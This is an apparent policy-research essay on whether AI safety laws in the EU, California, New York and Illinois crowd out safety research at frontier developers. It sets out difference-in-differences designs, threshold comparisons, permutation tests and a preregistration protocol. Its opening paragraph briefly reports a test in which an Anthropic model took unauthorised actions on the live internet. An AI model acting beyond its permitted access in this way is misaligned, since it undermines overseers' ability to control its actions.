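Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators compete with developers for the small group of people who can test frontier models. Demand for this work grew in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, and Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents.

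A researcher who leaves a developer for one of these organisations may continue the same research. Suppose a developer loses 12 safety researchers in a year. Five go to a government institute and four to a rival developer, and all nine continue their research. The other three join an audit firm, where they check whether companies have followed their own procedures. The developer has lost 12 safety researchers, but the field has lost only three. The displacement ratio should start from the 12, because crowding out concerns research at the company. An assessment of whether the world has less safety research should use the three.

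The law might not have caused either number. The three who joined the audit firm probably left because of Illinois's audit requirement, if the firm hired them to prepare for it. The five who joined the institute might have left anyway, because public institutes and nonprofits were testing models before the laws took effect. But regulation does cause some public hiring, since the EU's AI Office needs technical staff to judge the reports companies send it.

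Anthropic's stock market listing could also cause departures. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. Employees who can sell valuable shares may retire, start companies or take lower-paid jobs at nonprofits. Some of these departures could come in 2027, soon after New York's and Illinois's duties begin.

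An investigator who tracks whether individual authors still publish could also record where they work each year, which is more informative than comparing headcounts. Interviews with those who left would show whether new legal duties were part of the reason. Headcounts can also mislead because a developer that hires two graduates after losing one experienced researcher has more staff but may do less research for a year or more.

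The table shows how each cause would mislead someone who ignored it.

| Cause | Direction of bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Counts rise, towards crowding in; shares usually fall, towards crowding out | Compare with the company's other research teams |
| Incidents and pauses | Paused training raises safety's share of compute, towards crowding in; staff moved to security look like compliance work that the law added | See whether the change fades; compare with developers that had no incident |
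| Competition | Safety research falls, towards crowding out | Compare legal and voluntary documents over time; match dates to rivals' releases |
| Earlier voluntary practice | The law seems to add more compliance work than it did, so the displacement ratio is too close to 0 | Count work done only for the law |
| Anticipation | The law seems to add less compliance work than it did, so the ratio is too far from 0; early losses of research go unnoticed | Use a baseline from before companies expected the law |
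| Automated research | Papers rise, towards crowding in; research staff may fall, towards crowding out | Compare output per researcher on topics the laws don't cover |
| Automated compliance | Compliance staff stay few, so the ratio is too far from 0 | Record hours and compute for each task |
| Rival employers | Research staff fall at the company, towards crowding out, even if the field loses nobody | Follow named researchers to their next jobs |

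## Natural experiments in how the rules apply

No published study appears to have measured how the AI laws have affected safety research at any developer. Estimating this requires a natural experiment, in which a rule applies to some companies, dates or topics and not others, for reasons unrelated to how much safety research anyone does. The AI laws offer several candidates, but all of them have flaws.

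### The nearest evidence

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) is the closest attempt at a natural experiment, and it compares AI patent applications from the EU and the United States. EU applications in 2021 were 97.9 percent above their 2016 to 2020 average, while American applications were 78.6 percent above theirs, a difference of about 19 percentage points in the EU's favor. But the comparison treats the AI Act as starting in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, more than four years before the duties on general-purpose models began. Comparing by location also doesn't separate developers who must comply from those who don't, because the Act covers American developers that offer their models in Europe.

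They also built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that had tracked the EU's AI patenting before 2021. The United States made up half of the mixture, and Britain, South Korea and Switzerland made up the rest. In 2021 the EU's share of patents in AI was 3.8 percentage points higher than the mixture's. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the calculation 11 times, each time treating a different country as if the Act applied to it. The EU's result ranked seventh of the 12 (p = 0.583), so it was not unusual.

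Their results on privacy law depend heavily on which patents they count. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, privacy patents grew by 22.6 percent in the EU and 47.4 percent in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which they treat as higher quality, growth was 70.9 percent in the EU and 44.2 percent in the United States. Someone who chose the measure after seeing both results could have argued either that the regulation encouraged privacy innovation or that it discouraged it.

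GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* studied 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU relative to the United States. Data protection rules seemed to cause most of these cases, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The data cover only the first ten months of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and end before enforcement began. Release timing also doesn't measure how much time researchers spend on paperwork.

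Interviews offer some support for crowding in. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, cites several studies in which staff used existing and expected laws to win investment in responsible AI work. This seems to work best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. But responsible AI is a much broader field than safety research, and some of the investment may have paid for compliance. The models by Laufer and colleagues and by Tsoy predict how companies might respond to regulation, but they don't measure how any company actually responded.

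### Difference-in-differences

The usual method for analysing a natural experiment is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one:

Effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The company in the first section had 160 safety researchers before a rule and 180 after it. Suppose a similar company outside the rule went from 160 to 190 over the same period. The effect is 20 − 30 = −10, so the rule left the regulated company with 10 fewer researchers than it would otherwise have had. If compliance staff rose from 40 to 70 at the regulated company and from 40 to 45 at the other, the rule added 25 compliance posts. The displacement ratio is then 10/25, or 0.4.

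This calculation uses the other company's growth to estimate what would have happened without the rule. It is valid only if both companies would have changed by the same amount without the rule, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can observe whether this is true, but investigators can check whether the two companies changed by similar amounts over several years beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more believable. Even so, two developers that grew by similar amounts until 2025 could diverge in 2026 because one of them had a security breach.

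Investigators also have to decide whether to compare the number of researchers each company added or the percentage growth. Suppose the regulated company goes from 160 researchers to 180 while the comparison company goes from 80 to 95. The regulated company added 20 people and the comparison company added 15, so the effect is +5, which is crowding in. But the comparison company's research staff grew by 18.75 percent. At that rate the regulated company would have reached 190, so the effect is −10, which is crowding out. Percentages are usually the better choice for frontier developers because they differ so much in size, but investigators should choose one measure before they see the data.

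### Thresholds for compute and revenue

The EU's heavier duties apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^25 operations (arithmetic steps) and offer it in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. Kodama and Chen explain that California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a framework and sending the state quarterly risk summaries, apply only to covered developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

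In principle, investigators could compare developers just above a threshold with those just below it. A company whose largest model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations should resemble one whose largest took 0.9 × 10^26 in nearly everything except its legal duties. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, when they have many observations near the threshold. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and few of them are likely to be near either threshold at any one time.

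The revenue threshold is no more useful. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so few companies can pass the compute threshold with revenue below $500 million. Those that do may not stay below $500 million for long. Anthropic's revenue rose from below the threshold in 2024 to about nine times the threshold in 2025.

Companies can also adjust to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may have an incentive to game the rules because it isn't obvious what counts as training compute. Suppose a company uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.2 × 10^26 to generate artificial training data for it. The model is above California's threshold only if both amounts count. The company could also train a slightly smaller model. The group just below the threshold would then include companies that had deliberately avoided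 the duties, and these may already have cared less about safety.

If many developers reported models just under 10^26 operations and few reported models just over it, that would suggest they consider the duties costly. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are probably too rough to show this pattern, but regulators could look for it.

California holds each company to its published framework, so differences in how demanding the frameworks are provide another kind of variation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. If compliance crowds out research, companies with more demanding frameworks should lose more research. But those companies probably also have more safety researchers and more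 enthusiasm for the subject, so their research might grow faster for reasons unrelated to the law.

### Dates and enforcement

The laws have different start dates, but the same few developers are subject to nearly all of them, so it is hard to find companies not yet covered to use as a comparison group. When California's duties began in January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been subject to the EU's for five months. Comparing them with developers covered only by the EU would show only the effect of California's additional duties.

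The effects of laws may also not appear on the dates they take effect. Tomić and Dragičević found that a running total of EU policy documents on privacy predicted privacy patents well. Once they included it, the date the data protection regulation took effect explained almost nothing more. They conclude that companies respond to signals that accumulate over years. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a running total can only rise and so behaves much like a time trend. But if they are right, a chart of safety research would show no break in August 2025 or January 2026 even if the laws had a large effect.

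Enforcement varies more than the duties do. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

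Investigators can't compare companies that received a safety request with companies that didn't, because the Commission hasn't named the recipients. The Commission also chooses whom to question for reasons closely tied to safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies were already changing their safety work because of those incidents, so a comparison would count changes caused by the incidents as effects of the questioning.

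January 2027 will be an especially bad date to study, because researchers won't be able to use timing alone to separate the effects of new state laws from those of a voluntary accord with the White House. New York's duties and the first stage of Illinois's begin on January 1. Six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the accord. Each has promised to have its own staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

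January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin, looked like the best date for a natural experiment, but the accord also makes it less useful. The audits add one clearly new duty, though companies that have already employed an outside auditor for a year will have less to change.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice seems to offer a simple comparison, because Meta refused to sign it while the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act (Kroet, 2025).

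However, Meta is still bound by the Act, so comparing it with the signatories can't show the effect of regulation. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines, under which companies outside the Code are expected to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing. Meta could therefore have more compliance work than the signatories. At most, the comparison would show the effect of the Code's specific commitments, such as the one on resources for risk management teams.

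Meta also chose to reject the Code, and whatever led it to do so could affect how much safety research it does. Its relationship with European regulators was already different. GovAI found that Meta had delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the dataset. Meta's status could change as well, since companies may sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

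xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025) reported. The chapters it left out cover transparency and copyright. For a study of safety research, xAI therefore belongs with the signatories.

### The vetoed California bill and federal moves

California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of at least $100 million, to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Because the veto created no new duties, its date can serve as a placebo. If compliance postings rose as much in the months after the veto as they did after SB 53's duties began in January 2026, SB 53 probably didn't cause the later rise.

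The placebo is imperfect because companies may have prepared for SB 1047 while it still looked likely to pass. A rise in compliance hiring in mid-2024 followed by a fall after the veto would be evidence of anticipation, so investigators should look at the months before and after the veto. OpenAI also released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, around the time of the veto. Other developers soon adopted the approach, which could have changed their research priorities regardless of what happened to the bill.

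Removing a duty that companies already meet would be more informative. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If a court suspended SB 53 and the law had been crowding out research, compliance work should fall and research should recover. But the EU's duties would remain, and companies might keep their compliance staff in case an appeal restored the law. The order came three weeks before SB 53's duties began, so companies may have doubted from the start that the law would last and held back on hiring.

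### Comparing topics within one company

The most promising design compares research topics within the same company. The laws require developers to assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, so developers have to run evaluations on these. No law requires them to study interpretability for its own sake. If a developer's evaluation research grows after a law takes effect and its interpretability research doesn't, company growth, a new chief executive, a pause in training or a good year for revenue can't explain the difference, as long as they affect both topics equally. Each developer serves as its own comparison, so investigators don't need to find an unregulated company that resembles OpenAI.

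The weakness of this design is that both topics draw on the same staff. Difference-in-differences assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group, but a company may move interpretability researchers to evaluations because of the rule. In the table, three companies each start with 20 researchers on required topics and 30 on topics no law requires, and we assume that none of these numbers would have changed without the law.

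| What happens | Required topics | Unrequired topics | Difference-in-differences | Change in total research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave because of the paperwork | 20 to 25 | 30 to 15 | +20 | −10 |
| Researchers switch topics | 20 to 30 | 30 to 20 | +20 | 0 |
| The company hires more researchers | 20 to 40 | 30 to 30 | +20 | +20 |

The estimate is +20 in all three cases, although the companies' total research fell in one, stayed the same in another and rose in the third. The method adds any loss on unrequired topics to the gain on required ones, but the question is whether the gain is larger than the loss. The method is good at detecting that a law has redirected research, but it can't show by itself whether the law has crowded research in or out.

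Investigators can get around this by comparing both kinds of safety research with the company's capability research. Suppose capability research grows by half, from 300 people to 450. At the same rate, without the law, required topics would grow from 20 people to 30 and unrequired ones from 30 to 45. If the actual numbers are 45 and 35, the law added 15 people to required topics and removed 10 from unrequired ones, for a net gain of 5. The displacement ratio is 10/15, or 0.67, if required research counts as compliance, but if it counts as research, the law crowded in safety research. Capability teams also lose people to safety work, but losing 10 people out of 300 distorts the comparison much less than losing 10 out of 30. A bigger problem is that competition may make capability research grow faster than safety research would have grown without the law, which would make the law look worse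 than it is.

Research topics also shift for reasons unrelated to the laws. The move from interpretability towards evaluations, for example, began well before them. University papers can help correct for this, because the laws don't cover universities. Suppose companies went from one evaluation paper per interpretability paper to two, while universities went from one to 1.6. The companies' ratio would then be 25 percent higher than if they had followed the universities' trend (2 / 1.6 = 1.25). That estimate could be too low if the laws also led universities to study evaluations.

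The EU's law covers harmful manipulation but California's doesn't, so research on manipulation provides a further check. If the EU's law affects research, work on manipulation should start to grow when work on the other required topics does, and it should not speed up further when California's law takes effect.

### A precedent from energy patents

Economists have found something like this inside energy companies. Popp and Newell (2012), in *Where does energy R&D come from?*, asked whether companies that patented more alternative energy inventions patented fewer of other kinds. They did. An earlier version of the paper, Popp and Newell's *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (2009), sets out the method. In simplified form, it estimates:

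Other patents = β × energy patents + λ × last year's other patents + financial controls + company effect + year effect

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of them in a given year. A β of 0 means no crowding out, and −1 means that each additional energy patent replaces one other patent. The earlier version estimated β at slightly below −1 for 31 alternative energy companies, which suggests full crowding out. But the estimate was statistically significant in only one of the six main versions of the model, and the instrumental variables were weak. The earlier version found no evidence of crowding out among 13 car companies, though that sample was small.

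The earlier version also looked at what the companies gave up. Among 12 oil refiners, years with a higher share of alternative energy patents tended to have a lower share of refining patents, with a correlation of −0.70. Between 1973 and 1987, the same was true of patents on drilling wells. An energy policy that reduces research on extracting fossil fuels may be working as intended. Similarly, how much is lost when a safety project is dropped depends on what it would have found, which counting projects doesn't measure.

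The two versions differ on why the displacement happened. In 2009 Popp and Newell thought companies might lack the money to pursue every profitable idea. By 2012 they had concluded that companies were switching to more profitable research. The distinction would matter for AI regulation. If a developer drops interpretability projects because its safety budget is fixed, a larger budget could bring them back. If it drops them because evaluations have become more valuable to the company, a larger budget might just pay for more evaluations.

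Popp and Newell studied how companies responded to changing energy markets, but they cite a survey that is more relevant to the AI laws because it covers responses to a legal duty. In 2003 the economist Thomas Roediger-Schluga found that after Austria adopted new standards for volatile organic compounds, which include many solvents, most of the Austrian firms he surveyed had cancelled or postponed other R&D projects to do more environmental research. Nobody has published a similar survey of AI developers, though it would be cheap to run.

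### Too few companies

Nine AI developers observed for four years would provide 36 observations, compared with the 608 Popp and Newell had on alternative energy companies. With so few companies, standard formulas for statistical significance are unreliable, so researchers usually use permutation tests. They reassign the "treated" label, meaning affected by the rule, in every possible way and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

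Suppose a rule applies to only one of nine companies, and that company's safety research falls more than any other's. If the rule had no effect, each of the nine was equally likely to have the largest fall, so the p-value is 1/9, or 0.11. A larger fall wouldn't lower it, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Comparing Meta with eight signatories of the Code has the same limit, because there are only nine ways to choose the non-signatory.

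| Treated companies out of nine | Possible assignments | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 126 | 0.008 |

With four treated companies out of nine, the lowest possible p-value is 1/126, but even reaching 0.05 takes a nearly perfect pattern. Suppose investigators rank the companies from the largest fall in safety research to the smallest and add up the ranks of the treated four. If those four rank first, second, third and sixth, the p-value is 4/126, or 0.032, but if the last of them ranks seventh instead, it is 7/126, or 0.056. One treated company that hired well for unrelated reasons could therefore push the p-value above 0.05.

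More years of data would make each company's estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the lowest possible p-value. Tomić and Dragičević had the same problem because, with 12 places to compare, their p-value could not have been below 1/12, or 0.083. The test also assumes that any company could have received the label, which isn't true of Meta because it chose not to sign.

The topic comparison does better here too. If investigators divide safety research into eight topics, four of them required by law, there are 70 ways to choose the four, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Treating the nine companies as separate experiments, and swapping the required and unrequired labels independently within each, would lower the limit to 1/512. But this would exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because the laws require much the same topics of every company and a new fashion for evaluations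 would affect all nine at once.

### A protocol

With data this thin, investigators could find support for either side by trying enough measures and dates. They should publish their choices before they see the results, and start saving data that companies may delete or change:

- Job adverts, with their full text, pay ranges and dates. Epoch AI's archive covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and someone should do the same for Google, Meta and xAI.
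- Every version of each company's safety framework and voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a record of the changes.
- Dated copies of the Commission's list of signatories, which it updates continuously.
- Papers, blog posts and system cards from a fixed list of sources, with the date each first appeared.
- Financial filings. Gan was able to work out roughly how one developer divided its spending on compute from its 2026 accounts.
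- Answers to a short annual survey, modelled on the Austrian one, that asks research leads which projects they cancelled or postponed to meet a legal duty. It should start soon, because people forget projects that never began.

Investigators should also fix the list of required topics, the choice between headcounts and percentages, and two baselines. The first baseline, calendar year 2023, is early enough to avoid most anticipation of the rules, though the EU had already proposed its law. The second, the 12 months to July 2025, better reflects the companies' current size. If the results differ, investigators should report both.

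The dates to fix are listed below. Job postings can be tracked from each date onward, but any analysis of papers must allow for the lag of nine to 18 months described earlier.

| Date | What happened or will happen | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Placebo |
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties begin | Test all required topics, including manipulation |
| September 29, 2025 | SB 53 becomes law | Test for anticipation in job postings |
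| January 1, 2026 | California's duties begin | Test required topics, with manipulation as a check |
| August 2, 2026 | EU enforcement begins | Test whether enforcement adds to the effect |
| December 31, 2026 to January 31, 2027 | White House accord deadlines; New York's and Illinois's duties begin | Treat as a single event |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's audits begin | Test audit work, allowing for auditors hired under the accord |

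The next table shows which results should count as evidence of crowding out and which of crowding in. "Up" and "down" mean relative to the company's capability research, after correcting for trends in university papers. A change should count only if it exceeds a minimum size investigators set in advance. Five departures from a safety team of 50 are a 10 percent drop, so a minimum of 20 percent would be sensible for a single company.

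| Required research | Unrequired research | Total safety research | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or flat | Down | Down | Crowding out |
| Up | Down by about the same amount | Flat | Redirection: crowding out only if required research counts as compliance |
| Up | Flat or up | Up | Crowding in |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | No detectable effect, which could also mean too little data |

No row should count if the indicators moved as much around the SB 1047 veto, or if leaving out any one company makes the result disappear. A finding of crowding out would be more convincing if pay for safety researchers rose at the same time and research leads reported cancelled projects. New evaluation methods in papers or system cards would strengthen a finding of crowding in, since a company can raise its count of required research by relabelling routine tests.

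Researchers who want to study California's law need to preregister their measures soon. The papers it affects should all be out by July 2027, and after that it will be hard to show that anyone chose the measures before seeing the results.
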